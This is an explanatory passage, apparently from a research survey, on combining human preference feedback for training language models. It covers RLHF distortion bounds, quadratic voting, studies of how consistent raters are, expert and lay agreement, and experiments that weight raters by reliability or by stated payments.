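At c = 1, a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 only 73% of the time, and the limit is 1.08, so a good method loses little average utility. At c = 5, the person picks the better answer 99.3% of the time, and the limit is 2.5. At c = 10, the limit is 5.0, so even the best method may deliver only a fifth of the possible average utility.

The worst case is a small minority that cares a lot facing a majority that is nearly indifferent. Suppose c = 5, and a fifth of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining four fifths value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20, and every other answer has 0.08. The minority almost always picks the special answer and the majority picks it 38% of the time, so the special answer wins almost exactly half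 of its comparisons. The other answers also win half of their comparisons against each other. Because the data look like coin flips, a method has no way to identify the special answer, even though its average utility is two and a half times that of the others.

One method, Nash learning from human feedback, does reach the limit. It skips the scores and looks for a model whose answers no other permitted model would beat more than half the time. The guarantee for ordinary RLHF is weaker. Gölz and colleagues show that if training can move the model any distance from its starting version, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the limit and, when c is large, at least about c, which is twice the limit.

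They also found cases in which RLHF does far worse when it has to stay close to the starting model. Suppose that c = 10 and there are three answers, X, Y and Z. Nearly everyone values Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0, but three people in ten thousand value only Y. Almost all the comparisons are against Z, which nearly always wins. The scores of X and Y are therefore determined by their few wins against Z, and Y gets slightly more of these because of the people who value only Y. Suppose also that the starting model almost never writes Z, and the penalty for moving away from that model prevents it from learning to. That leaves X and Y, and training favors Y, although X gives people over 300 times as much utility on average.

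In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argue that such results are too pessimistic about RLHF. (Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) They attribute these results to the mismatch in the example, where raters mostly judged an answer that the starting model hardly ever writes. They analyse a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the scores can be. In a representative case, its distortion grows roughly in proportion to c times the size of the mismatch, measured on a logarithmic scale. When there is no mismatch, its distortion is within a constant factor of the best any method can achieve.

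This answers the most alarming criticism of RLHF and gives developers a practical precaution, which is to have raters compare answers that the starting model would actually write. But the loss that comes from using comparisons remains, so RLHF can be close to the best possible method and still miss the answer that a passionate minority needs.

Better data could reduce that loss. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person can be enough, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strong their preference is.

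A developer can also let the answer vary between users. Brodkey and colleagues train a model that can respond differently to different groups, even when the groups overlap. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. In our example, a chatbot could give A to three people and B to two, and nobody would have to compare how strong their preferences are. This doesn't work when one person's answer affects others, as when raters disagree about whether a chatbot should explain how to make a weapon.

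### Quadratic voting

Developers could ask people directly how strongly they feel, but this rewards exaggeration. If each of the three A supporters reports a strength of 3 instead of 1, A wins by a total of nine to six.

Wojtowicz and colleagues study rules that make exaggeration pointless by counting only which side each person is on. Under these rules, a small group with a very strong preference can lose to a large majority that hardly cares, and there is no limit to how much welfare can be lost this way. They tested one such rule, which settles each question as a randomly chosen participant would, on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The loss was limited in all four datasets. However, they estimated strength of preference by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to each person's choices, so some of what they measured as strength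 may be how consistently people chose.

Quadratic voting lets people express how strongly they prefer an option, but makes them pay for exaggerating. A person can buy any number of votes, v, for v² dollars, so one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9. The option with more votes wins.

To see how many votes someone should buy, suppose that one more vote raises their side's chance of winning by q, and that winning is worth u dollars to them. The extra vote is then worth q × u. Its cost is the rate at which v² rises, which is 2v. It pays to keep buying until the two are equal:

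q × u = 2v, so v = q × u / 2.

If q, the amount each vote adds to the chance of winning, is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to how much they value winning. Suppose winning is worth $10 to each of three A supporters and $30 to each of two B supporters, and each vote adds 20 percentage points to the chance of winning. Each A supporter buys one vote for $1, and each B supporter buys three for $9. B wins by six votes to three, the same ratio as the total value each side places on winning, $60 to $30. Anyone who exaggerates how much they care has to buy extra votes that cost more than they are worth to that person.

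People buy votes in proportion to the strength of their preference only if the cost rises with the square of the number of votes. If every vote had the same price, anyone who valued an extra vote above that price would keep buying. If v votes cost v³, people would buy in proportion to the square root of that strength, and a strength of 3 would count only 1.7 times as much as a strength of 1.

Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, turn this argument into a theorem. They prove that the expected share of value lost through wrong decisions approaches zero as the number of voters grows. The proof assumes that there are two options and that each voter privately knows how much winning is worth to them. These values are drawn independently from a distribution that everybody knows, and they lie within a fixed range. It also assumes that voters pay in money, act alone and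 respond optimally to one another, and that the outcome changes smoothly near a tie.

The proof is harder than the simple argument suggests, because q isn't the same for everyone. If most people favour one side, each buys very few votes, and the total number bought stays about the same however many people vote. A single person with an extreme opposing preference can then find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn the result. Lalley and Weyl show that the chance of there being such a person shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of voters, so the risk is more of a concern for a panel of fifty raters than for a national vote.

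The result can also fail if people coordinate. Suppose the three A supporters agree to act for their joint benefit. A win is worth $30 to the group, so each member buys three votes instead of one, and A wins nine to six. *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl, 2015) explains that, in general, a group of M people buys M times as many votes as its members would buy separately. Weyl estimates that three to seven people with extreme preferences could do serious damage in a vote of the whole Californian electorate if nobody expected them to collude. It would take nearly 100 if each member had to be better off keeping to the deal than breaking it. These figures come from approximations that Weyl hasn't proved rigorously.

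Fake accounts have the same effect. Three votes cost $9 from one account, but only $3 from three accounts that buy one each. If every A supporter opens three accounts and buys one vote with each, A again wins by nine to six. Weyl argues that fraud would have to be very ambitious to succeed in a large population, and that the authorities would probably notice it. A company that hires anonymous raters online would need to check identities much more carefully than if raters simply clicked on the better answer.

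Unequal wealth can change the result even when everyone follows the rules. Suppose the A supporters are rich, so a dollar matters only a third as much to them as to the B supporters. They are then willing to pay $30 each for an outcome they only mildly prefer. Each buys three votes, and A again wins nine to six. This result is still efficient under the theorem, which defines value in dollars.

### Equal budgets and rescaled ratings

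Weyl's preferred version removes the advantage of wealth by replacing dollars with credits. The Big Questions' *Quadratic Voting* (2018) gives the example of issuing every voter 100 credits a year to spend across that year's referendums. But credits don't measure the same thing as dollars, because they have no use outside voting.

If our five people have only one issue to vote on, each spends all 100 credits on it. Each gets ten votes, since 10² = 100, so the vote reduces to majority rule and A wins by 30 to 20.

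With several issues, people spread their credits so that the last credit spent on each does equally much good. If one more vote has the same effect on every issue, this makes a person's votes proportional to their strengths, but the budget fixes the overall scale:

votes on an issue = strength on that issue × √(budget / sum of the person's squared strengths).

Suppose there is a second issue that the A supporters don't care about and the B supporters care about with a strength of 4. Each A supporter still casts ten votes on the first issue. Each B supporter has strengths of 3 and 4, and so casts six votes on the first issue and eight on the second, which uses up 36 + 64 = 100 credits. A wins the first issue by 30 votes to 12, even though the sum of strengths on that issue favours B by six to three.

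The B supporters would cast the same votes if their strengths were 30 and 40. Multiplying all of a person's strengths by ten leaves the votes unchanged, because it also multiplies the square root of the sum of squares by ten. A credit budget therefore measures which issues matter most to each person, not who cares most overall. This is a defect if the aim is to maximize the sum of strengths, but it may be an advantage for a developer who wants raters to set their own priorities within equal budgets.

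Rescaling raters' scores works in much the same way. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's willingness to pay by the standard deviation of that rater's answers, a measure of how widely they vary. A rater who offers $1, $2 and $3 for three improvements has the same rescaled scores as one who offers $10, $20 and $30. If ratings for and against an answer average to zero, and everyone rates the same number of pairs, this rescaling is equivalent to giving all raters the same quadratic budget.

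Whitfill and Slocum justify the rescaling with a theorem that multiplying utilities by a constant doesn't change the preference they represent. That is true for one person, but in a pool of raters, dividing one person's numbers by ten changes the total and can change which answer wins. The rater who offered $30 may be richer, may use large numbers freely, or may have much more at stake. Rescaling removes all three differences, and no one can tell from the ratings alone which of them was present.

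## Studies of raters: how stable their answers are and how experts differ

Estimating a rater's reliability or strength of preference makes sense only if the rater has a preference to measure. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no real opinion. More recent studies have examined whether people who rate AI answers do the same, and whether experts are more dependable.

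### Opinions that form during the question

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions on different occasions, their answers often had little to do with each other. Many seemed to have no settled view. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues write in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that results change dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

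People may also construct a preference on the spot, out of whatever the question brings to mind. For example, they choose differently when a 90% survival rate is described as a 10% mortality rate. A constructed preference can still be informative. Someone who picks answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer can reasonably train on it. Training on a constructed preference becomes a problem when the choice depends on something the model shouldn't learn, such as the wording of the question.

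In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly raters hold their choices. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and explained each choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. The raters did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One person had picked a sensible account of why people link Lucifer with the morning star. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the same person praised it as "specific and accurate".

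This suggests that written justifications are a poor check on raters, since people will readily justify the opposite of what they chose. However, about 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, so some may have noticed and not said so. The result also doesn't show that the original clicks, which are what a developer trains on, were careless.

### Tests of consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. A genuine preference should stay the same when the question is repeated or reworded or the order is changed, and it should fit the person's views on related items. They looked for answers that failed these tests in PRISM and in the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

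One test of consistency over time used 683 pairs of near-identical prompts in PRISM for which the same person had scored the answers. The scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 pairs, or 20%. Only 65 of those 136 pairs also had the same answer, so in the rest the person may have had good reason to score the answers differently.

In 44 cases, the same person gave different scores to the same answer from the same model, with an average gap of 35 points. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors in doing the task and one as a real but unsettled view.

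The researchers based these labels largely on their own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content, so they labeled all the greetings non-attitudes. But PRISM participants score several models' answers to the same prompt, and the score for a greeting may depend on the other answers it was scored alongside. The 44 cases also can't be used to estimate how often raters contradict themselves, because the researchers selected them for their differing scores.

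For the wording test, the researchers used seven pairs of similar prompts from PluriHarms. They judged that three of the pairs made equivalent requests, but in 17% of cases a person's two ratings for such a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. In each of the other four pairs, the researchers considered one prompt worse, but in 8% of cases a person clearly rated the other one as worse.

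Large gaps were common for the reactor prompts (24%) and for a pair about finding weaknesses in software (22%), but not for a pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives (5%). Both Goldman Sachs prompts are obviously harmless, which makes them easy to rate alike. The difference may also arise because people who don't know how a reactor works can't easily tell that two technical requests amount to the same thing. If so, some of what looks like a constructed preference is a lack of knowledge, and experts would rate such pairs more consistently.

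Ghafouri and colleagues also propose showing raters the same two answers in the opposite order, but they didn't run this test. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a similar one, in which raters judged how similar two answers were, then saw some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Their ratings were highly stable. They were judging similarity rather than preference, but this suggests that raters can be consistent when the question is clear. However, *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement between raters from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, even though the raters confirmed that the task was the same. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

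The results of such tests would feed into the reliability score by which a developer could multiply each rater's loss. Each test contributes the share of repeated items on which the rater gives the same answer, or comes within about 15 points on a 100-point scale. (The check on related items uses a correlation instead.)

When raters compare two answers, weighting them by how often they agree with themselves gives careless raters too much weight. Someone who flips a coin agrees with themselves half the time and scores 0.5. Someone who picks the answer they prefer 90% of the time agrees with themselves 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. The careful rater would therefore get only 1.6 times the weight of the coin-flipper, whereas the log-odds formula would give the coin-flipper no weight. Subtracting the 0.5 expected by chance would fix this.

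The score is also imprecise. With 20 repeated items, a rater whose long-run consistency is 80% could easily score anywhere from 60% to 95%. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, and they estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. A high score also doesn't mean that the rater answered the question the developer had in mind. Two raters can both be perfectly consistent even if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting.

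### The effect of removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. This figure doesn't come from repeated questions. They used language models to sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme with at least five prompts:

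inconsistency = (variance of the rater's scores within the theme) / (average variance of random sets of the same size from that rater's scores).

The ratio is near 0 when a rater scores all the prompts in a theme alike, and near 1 when the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across all topics. The researchers then split the raters at the median, so the filter removes half of them. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50.

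The paper's appendix gives a different count. Drawing all five raters from the more consistent half, instead of from everyone, flipped the labels of 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%). Drawing them from the less consistent half flipped 11. The headline figure may combine the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%, or it may be 17 out of about 91 prompts, if the simulation left some out. Removing a random half of the raters would probably flip some labels too, and without that baseline we can't tell how much of the change is due to consistency.

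The ratio may also penalize careful raters. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts of varying severity. Suppose one rater scores every weapons prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 10, while another scores serious prompts 90 and mild ones 10 in both themes. The first rater has a ratio of 0 and the second has a ratio close to 1. The filter would therefore keep the first rater, who scores by topic alone, and remove the second, who distinguishes serious prompts from mild ones.

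The more consistent half of raters rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that unstable judgments make the pooled result too permissive. The gap could also arise because some people judge by topic and others by severity. The ratings alone don't show which half is right about harm.

### Experts and lay raters on the same answers

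If raters sometimes lack knowledge, experts should notice things they miss. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on emotional support. GPT-5.6 replied to Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice. It was told to act as a friend, told to act as a therapist, or given no role. Two raters with clinical training and 94 members of the public judged whether the replies soothed the user, offered another way of seeing the situation, or endorsed the user's account of events and of who was to blame.

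| Agreement between | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Two lay raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Expert average and lay average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The lay figures in the second row are intraclass correlations (ICCs), which estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the answers rather than the raters. They are closely related to the kappas in the other rows. Two lay raters hardly agree on endorsement. If raters' errors were independent, an average would need about 27 lay raters to reach a reliability of 0.7 on endorsement, compared with six on soothing.

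A majority of the lay raters found endorsement in 18 (60%) of the 30 instances where both experts did. With so few instances, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The lay raters also rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4), although the friend endorsed users' accounts more and challenged them less. Training a model only on those helpfulness ratings would do little to favor one style over the other.

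This is a good case for giving experts more weight on whether a reply contains endorsement, but it doesn't settle whether endorsement is bad. Chi and colleagues note that endorsement can be appropriate, for example when someone has treated the user unfairly, and they didn't measure whether the replies affected anyone's wellbeing. The experts also agreed only modestly with each other (0.40).

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated the same 90 answers that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave to medical questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and gave ChatGPT the highest marks for accuracy, while the laypeople rated all three about equally. Each panel's average rating had a reliability of about 0.5, but the lay panel was twice as large. This implies low reliability for individual raters, about 0.16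 for a physician and 0.09 for a layperson.

The two groups answered different questions, however. Physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, while laypeople rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice. Among ChatGPT's answers, the ones that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. Patients are the best judges of whether they can follow an answer, so the laypeople weren't making an error. A developer who let physicians outvote patients on everything would lose information about which answers patients can follow.

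### Disagreement among experts

How reliable an expert panel looks can depend on what the experts are asked and how. *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) had six physicians rate 300 answers to patients' questions, with three physicians per answer. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.74 on whether an answer was correct, but only 0.24 on whether it communicated the risks. When they rated individual sentences instead of whole answers, agreement on correctness rose to about 0.9, while agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3.

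Three psychiatrists agreed much less in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). They rated 360 AI answers to invented mental-health prompts on eight factors, with ICCs from 0.09 to 0.30. On one factor they agreed less than chance would predict. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most damage.

In interviews, the psychiatrists attributed their ratings to different clinical philosophies, which prioritized safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context. Averaging their scores would produce a compromise that none of them would defend. Estimating their competence from agreement could be worse, because if two of them shared a philosophy, the method would mark the third as unreliable. Three people are too few to show how divided psychiatrists are in general, but their disagreement shows that shared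 training doesn't guarantee a shared standard.

Clearer questions may help more than better-qualified raters. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, studied 200 conversations in which a person offered support to someone with a personal problem, a role sometimes played by a chatbot. Median agreement (kappa) was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between experts and crowdworkers. But agreement between experts varied by question. It was 0.76 on whether a reply explored the other person's experiences, which is visible in the text, and only 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of those experiences.

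In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), raters who weren't clinical experts reached substantial agreement about replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, using criteria written with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. Agreement doesn't prove that the raters were right, but it suggests that one way to use expertise is to have experts write the criteria and then count every rater's answers equally.

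### Whom a consistency filter removes

Contradictory answers are a reason to trust a rater's judgment less, but they don't show that the rater has nothing at stake. Someone caring for a dying parent may waver about how frankly a chatbot should discuss assisted dying because both sides matter to them. None of these studies measured what raters stood to gain or lose. But counting random clicks doesn't give a person much of a say either. Asking again more clearly, or after discussion, might serve such a rater better than keeping or deleting the first answer.

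Filtering raters by consistency could also remove some social groups more than others. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for links between their inconsistency ratio and the traits of 97 PluriHarms raters, including sex, race, age, education, income and politics. They found only small effects and concluded that inconsistency isn't specific to particular groups.

Their estimates are less reassuring, with women's ratios 0.044 higher than men's when other traits are held equal. That is nearly half the typical difference between raters' average ratios, which is about 0.1. If the estimate is right and there are equal numbers of men and women, a cut at the median would remove about 60% of the women and 40% of the men. But the result falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and the study is too small to rule out either a difference of this size or no difference at all.

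The filter has a clearer effect on opinions, because it favors people who rate prompts as more harmful. Li and colleagues found that men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower harm ratings, but personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation. A filtered panel could therefore be noticeably stricter than the original with nearly the same demographic make-up.

Filtering raters by their agreement with other raters is riskier for minorities than filtering them by the consistency of their own answers. Jafari and colleagues cite DICES, a dataset of safety ratings in which demographic factors predicted who disagreed. A developer using either filter can compare the raters' backgrounds and average ratings before and after filtering, which takes almost no work if the backgrounds are on record.

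## Experiments that train models on weighted feedback

Weighting raters changes the training data but doesn't necessarily improve the model. The direct test is to train two models on the same judgments, one with weights and one without, and compare them. Researchers have done this with weights based on competence, on strength of preference and on how well the raters represent the public.

### Weighting by the agreement of reliable raters

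In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on real raters' judgments of which answer was more helpful. Their main dataset, MultiPref, has 227 raters.

Their method, RGPO, begins with Dawid and Skene's procedure and allows "tie" as a third verdict. This gives a likely verdict for each pair and a reliability score for each rater. RGPO drops the pairs whose likely verdict is a tie, then weights the others by

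weight = ½ × (1 + tanh(1 − H)).

H measures disagreement, with each vote counted in proportion to the rater's reliability. It is 0 when everyone picks the same answer and 1 when the votes are evenly split. Over this range, tanh rises from 0 to 0.76, so a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a three-to-one split among equally reliable raters gets 0.59, and an even split gets 0.5. The weighting is mild, since every pair that RGPO keeps counts at least 57% as much as a unanimous one.

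The baseline models treated all raters alike and gave every pair with a winner the same weight. Huang and colleagues compared the results on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which a language model judges whether the trained model's answers are better than GPT-4's. With DPO, RGPO raised Llama's score from 35.6% to 38.3% on AlpacaEval 2 (corrected for length) and from 43.7% to 46.6% on Arena-Hard.

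They also tried a second dataset and two variants of DPO, for 36 comparisons in all. RGPO scored higher in 32 of them, but only 15 of the gains were statistically significant, and ten of those came from one variant, SimPO. On the second dataset, ordinary SimPO cut Llama's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% before training to 6.1% afterwards. With RGPO the score was 26.1%, so by that measure the model was still worse than if it had not been trained on the ratings.

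The weights raised Llama's Arena-Hard score less than the inferred verdicts did. When Huang and colleagues kept the verdicts but removed the weights, Llama scored 45.4%, so the verdicts account for 1.7 points of the 2.9-point gain and the weights for 1.2. When they kept the weights but didn't estimate reliability, Llama scored 42.5%, slightly below ordinary DPO.

The inferred verdicts also remove a lot of data. Ties rose from 12% of MultiPref pairs to 29%, so another 1,753 pairs got a weight of zero. Huang and colleagues see these pairs as ambiguous examples that would confuse the model. That is reasonable if the raters were unsure, but a pair can also look ambiguous because people want different things. Dropping such pairs leaves the model with whatever tendencies it already had on the disputed question, which may not be neutral.

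It's also unclear how much RGPO relies on knowing who is competent. The second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't record who gave which rating, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone who gave the first rating of a pair as one rater, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on, and RGPO still helped. They argue that these stand-ins capture real differences in how people rated, and some positions did have consistently higher scores than others. But some of RGPO's gain may come simply from removing disputed pairs. In a separate test on MultiPref, they dropped the pairs that raters had felt least confident about and trained with ordinary DPO. This raised Llama's Arena-Hard score to 45.2%, a gain about half as large as RGPO's, but did little for its AlpacaEval score.

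### Estimating expertise during training

RGPO needs several judgments of each pair. REALM, the method of Ghiasvand and colleagues, can work with one judgment per item, because it compares each rater with the model it is training. It treats a rater's answer as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

P(rater's answer) = β × P(model's answer) + (1 − β) / K.

K is the number of choices, and β is the rater's expertise, from 0 to 1. If β is close to 0, the formula treats the answer as a guess, and the model learns almost nothing from it.

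Ghiasvand and colleagues first tested this on simulated raters answering multiple-choice questions. In the hardest case, one rater was right 90% of the time and two were right only 10% of the time. On four datasets with three or more choices, REALM gave the accurate rater a β between 0.84 and 0.98, and the other two 0.26 or less. Across all the simulations, it beat training on unweighted answers in 152 of 162 comparisons, by an average of five percentage points.

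REALM's estimates were much worse on PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physics, where the good rater got a β of only 0.28. With two choices, a random guess is right half the time, so skill is harder to tell apart from luck. This matters for RLHF because a rater who compares two answers also has two choices.

Even so, the largest improvement was on PIQA, where the biggest model got 26% of the questions right when trained on unweighted answers and 76% with REALM. Two raters were right only 10% of the time on these two-choice questions, so they usually gave the wrong answer. They outnumbered the good rater, and the unweighted model learned to answer wrongly. REALM gave both of them a β of about zero and relied on the good rater's answers. This presumably worked because the model already had some knowledge of everyday physics. On questions of taste, a model has no such knowledge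 to draw on, and its initial preferences are no more authoritative than a rater's.

The researchers also tested REALM on labels from real crowd workers. On the dataset of personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, it raised accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4% when each comment had one label. This was a favorable test, because the researchers had selected the 150 workers who agreed most with the reference answers and the 150 who agreed least. Weighting by competence can only help much if competence varies, and REALM made almost no difference on a dataset of emotions in Reddit comments, where all the raters were trained and similarly good.

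### Reversing a rater's votes

In REALM, β cannot go below zero, so at worst the method ignores a rater. Hosseini and colleagues let this number, which they call trust, become negative. If a rater with negative trust chooses A over B, their method counts that choice as a vote for B.

All the raters were simulated and judged clips of simulated robots. In one task, a robot had to sweep an object into a target. Three raters mostly preferred the better clip and a fourth mostly preferred the worse one. With signed trust, the robot succeeded in about 85% of attempts. It almost never succeeded when all four raters had equal weight, and with a method that filters out suspicious comparisons it succeeded about half as often as with signed trust.

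A rater who is reliably wrong can be more useful than one who guesses. In a walking task, Hosseini and colleagues used two reliable raters and three who chose at random. After 500 comparisons, the walker's average score was 263. When they replaced one random rater with one who consistently preferred the worse clip, the score was 533.

This depends on most raters being right. Training starts by trusting all raters equally and giving all clips the same score, so the first step is in effect a majority vote. The method found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one opponent, but in none with one reliable rater and three opponents. Starting with large random scores instead disrupted the vote, and the method then succeeded in only 36% of runs with the three reliable raters and one opponent.

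Of the ten raters who disagreed about feedback on short stories, three like gentle feedback, and the method would reverse their votes. If they gave in and chose blunt answers, the method would treat them as reliable and count those votes for blunt feedback too. They could avoid adding support for blunt feedback only by choosing at random or leaving the project.

The three can even hurt their own cause by choosing consistently. Suppose the seven choose the blunt answer 80% of the time and the three choose the gentle answer 95% of the time. Without the three, the blunt answers would lead by 1.39 points. If the three take part, the method gives them a trust of −1, because it scales everyone's trust so that the most consistent rater has a value of 1 or −1. The scores that best fit the raters' choices then put the blunt answers 2.94 points ahead, more than double their lead without the three.

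This applies to people who consistently disagree with the majority. Hosseini and colleagues also simulated a rater who gave reversed answers half the time, and the method assigned that rater a trust close to zero.

RGPO can have a similar effect because it relies on Dawid and Skene's procedure. Suppose it gives the seven a reliability of 0.95 and the three a reliability of 0.05. A pair on which they split seven to three then counts 96% as much as a unanimous pair, compared with 63% if all ten were equally reliable.

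*Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each recorded choice is correct, and trains the model partly on that choice and partly on its opposite. If raters are right 90% of the time, but the model gives the chosen answer only a 5% chance of being better, the choice has a 32% chance of being correct, so the model learns more from the opposite choice. Used with DPO, the method raised a Mistral model's AlpacaEval score from 28.5% to 35.5%. The data didn't identify the raters, so the researchers treated all the judgments as coming from one person, and the experiment didn't measure real differences between people.

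Cao and colleagues recognise that people can legitimately disagree, but write that for an algorithm seeking a single preference, such disagreements are "functionally equivalent to noise". This describes the algorithm fairly, but doesn't give the developer a reason to seek a single preference. Hosseini and colleagues are more cautious. They say that reversing a rater's feedback is appropriate only when raters share an objective, and warn that otherwise "inverting a dissenting source could override valid preferences".

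Ignoring the three raters would deny them a say, but reversing their votes would also attribute to them a view they reject. Reversal is easiest to justify when a rater misread the instructions and marked the worse answer every time. Anchor questions could reveal this, because such a rater would also get the factual questions backwards.

### Training on stated payments

To measure strength of preference, Whitfill and Slocum hired five people, a mix of undergraduates and experienced online raters, who made more than 25,000 judgments. For each pair of answers, the rater chose the better one and gave the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. One pair, a list of common data structures and a spreadsheet error message, had a value of 6.34. Another had a value of 0.13. Both of its answers explained the term "nuclear family", but one was a little more formal and informative.

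The raters didn't actually pay anything. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found no major difference between real and hypothetical payments, but people have little practice in pricing a single chatbot answer. For some of the data, the raters valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1, rather than in money. The extra question made each judgment take 6 to 10% longer. Only one person judged each training pair, and in a separate check the raters agreed with each other about 67% of the time.

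The payments affect training through a different loss. Ordinary DPO pushes the chosen answer's score further above the rejected answer's. The new version tries to make the lead match the payment by minimizing

(lead − payment)².

The payment acts like a weight at first. At the start of training the lead is zero and the pull on the model is proportional to the payment, so a judgment worth $6 pulls six times as hard as one worth $1. The pull weakens as the lead grows and stops when the lead equals the payment.

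Whitfill and Slocum rescale each rater's payments, so their experiments test whether it helps to know which improvements matter most to that rater. They do not test whether people who care more should get more weight.

The clearest result comes from an experiment in which they didn't train a language model. Raters judged two imaginary models that gave different answers to only three prompts. They stated their choice and payment for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. The payment method picked the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which the payment method got 44 right and DPO got 16 right. (These add up to more than 48 because either answer counted as right if the rater was indifferent.)

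This is good evidence that payments contain information that choices leave out. However, the same people supplied both the payments and the final verdicts, so the experiment mainly shows that people's payments fit their own overall judgment. The researchers had also piloted several versions and expanded one that gave promising results, which may have exaggerated the difference.

In a second experiment, a reward model replaced the raters and supplied the exact strength of each preference. Training on these strengths led to 50% more reward on average than ordinary DPO and took far fewer steps. This shows how useful perfect information about strength could be, but the payments real people state are much less precise.

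The third experiment used the real payments to train a Mistral model with seven billion parameters.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the rater on new comparisons | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Agrees when the difference is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Agrees when the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
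| Beats GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

On new comparisons, both models did little better than a coin flip, and training on payments added only half a point. The gain was 3.9 points when expensive comparisons counted for more. Payments shifted the model's training towards differences that raters valued highly, which made it worse on style. A developer may think this is a good trade. The style figures equal 6/9 and 5/9, so they may also come from very few examples.

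On Arena-Hard, the payment-trained model had a 5.9% win rate against GPT-4, compared with 3.8% for the model trained with ordinary DPO. That is a 55% relative increase, but both rates are low.

The results also depend heavily on the penalty strength β. At a tenth of the original β, the payment-trained model agreed with raters on 65% of new comparisons and ordinary DPO on 50%. At two and a half times the original β, both models agreed with raters on only 34%, which is worse than chance. Training on payments did at least as well as ordinary DPO at all three settings, but changing β moved its score by 31 points, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

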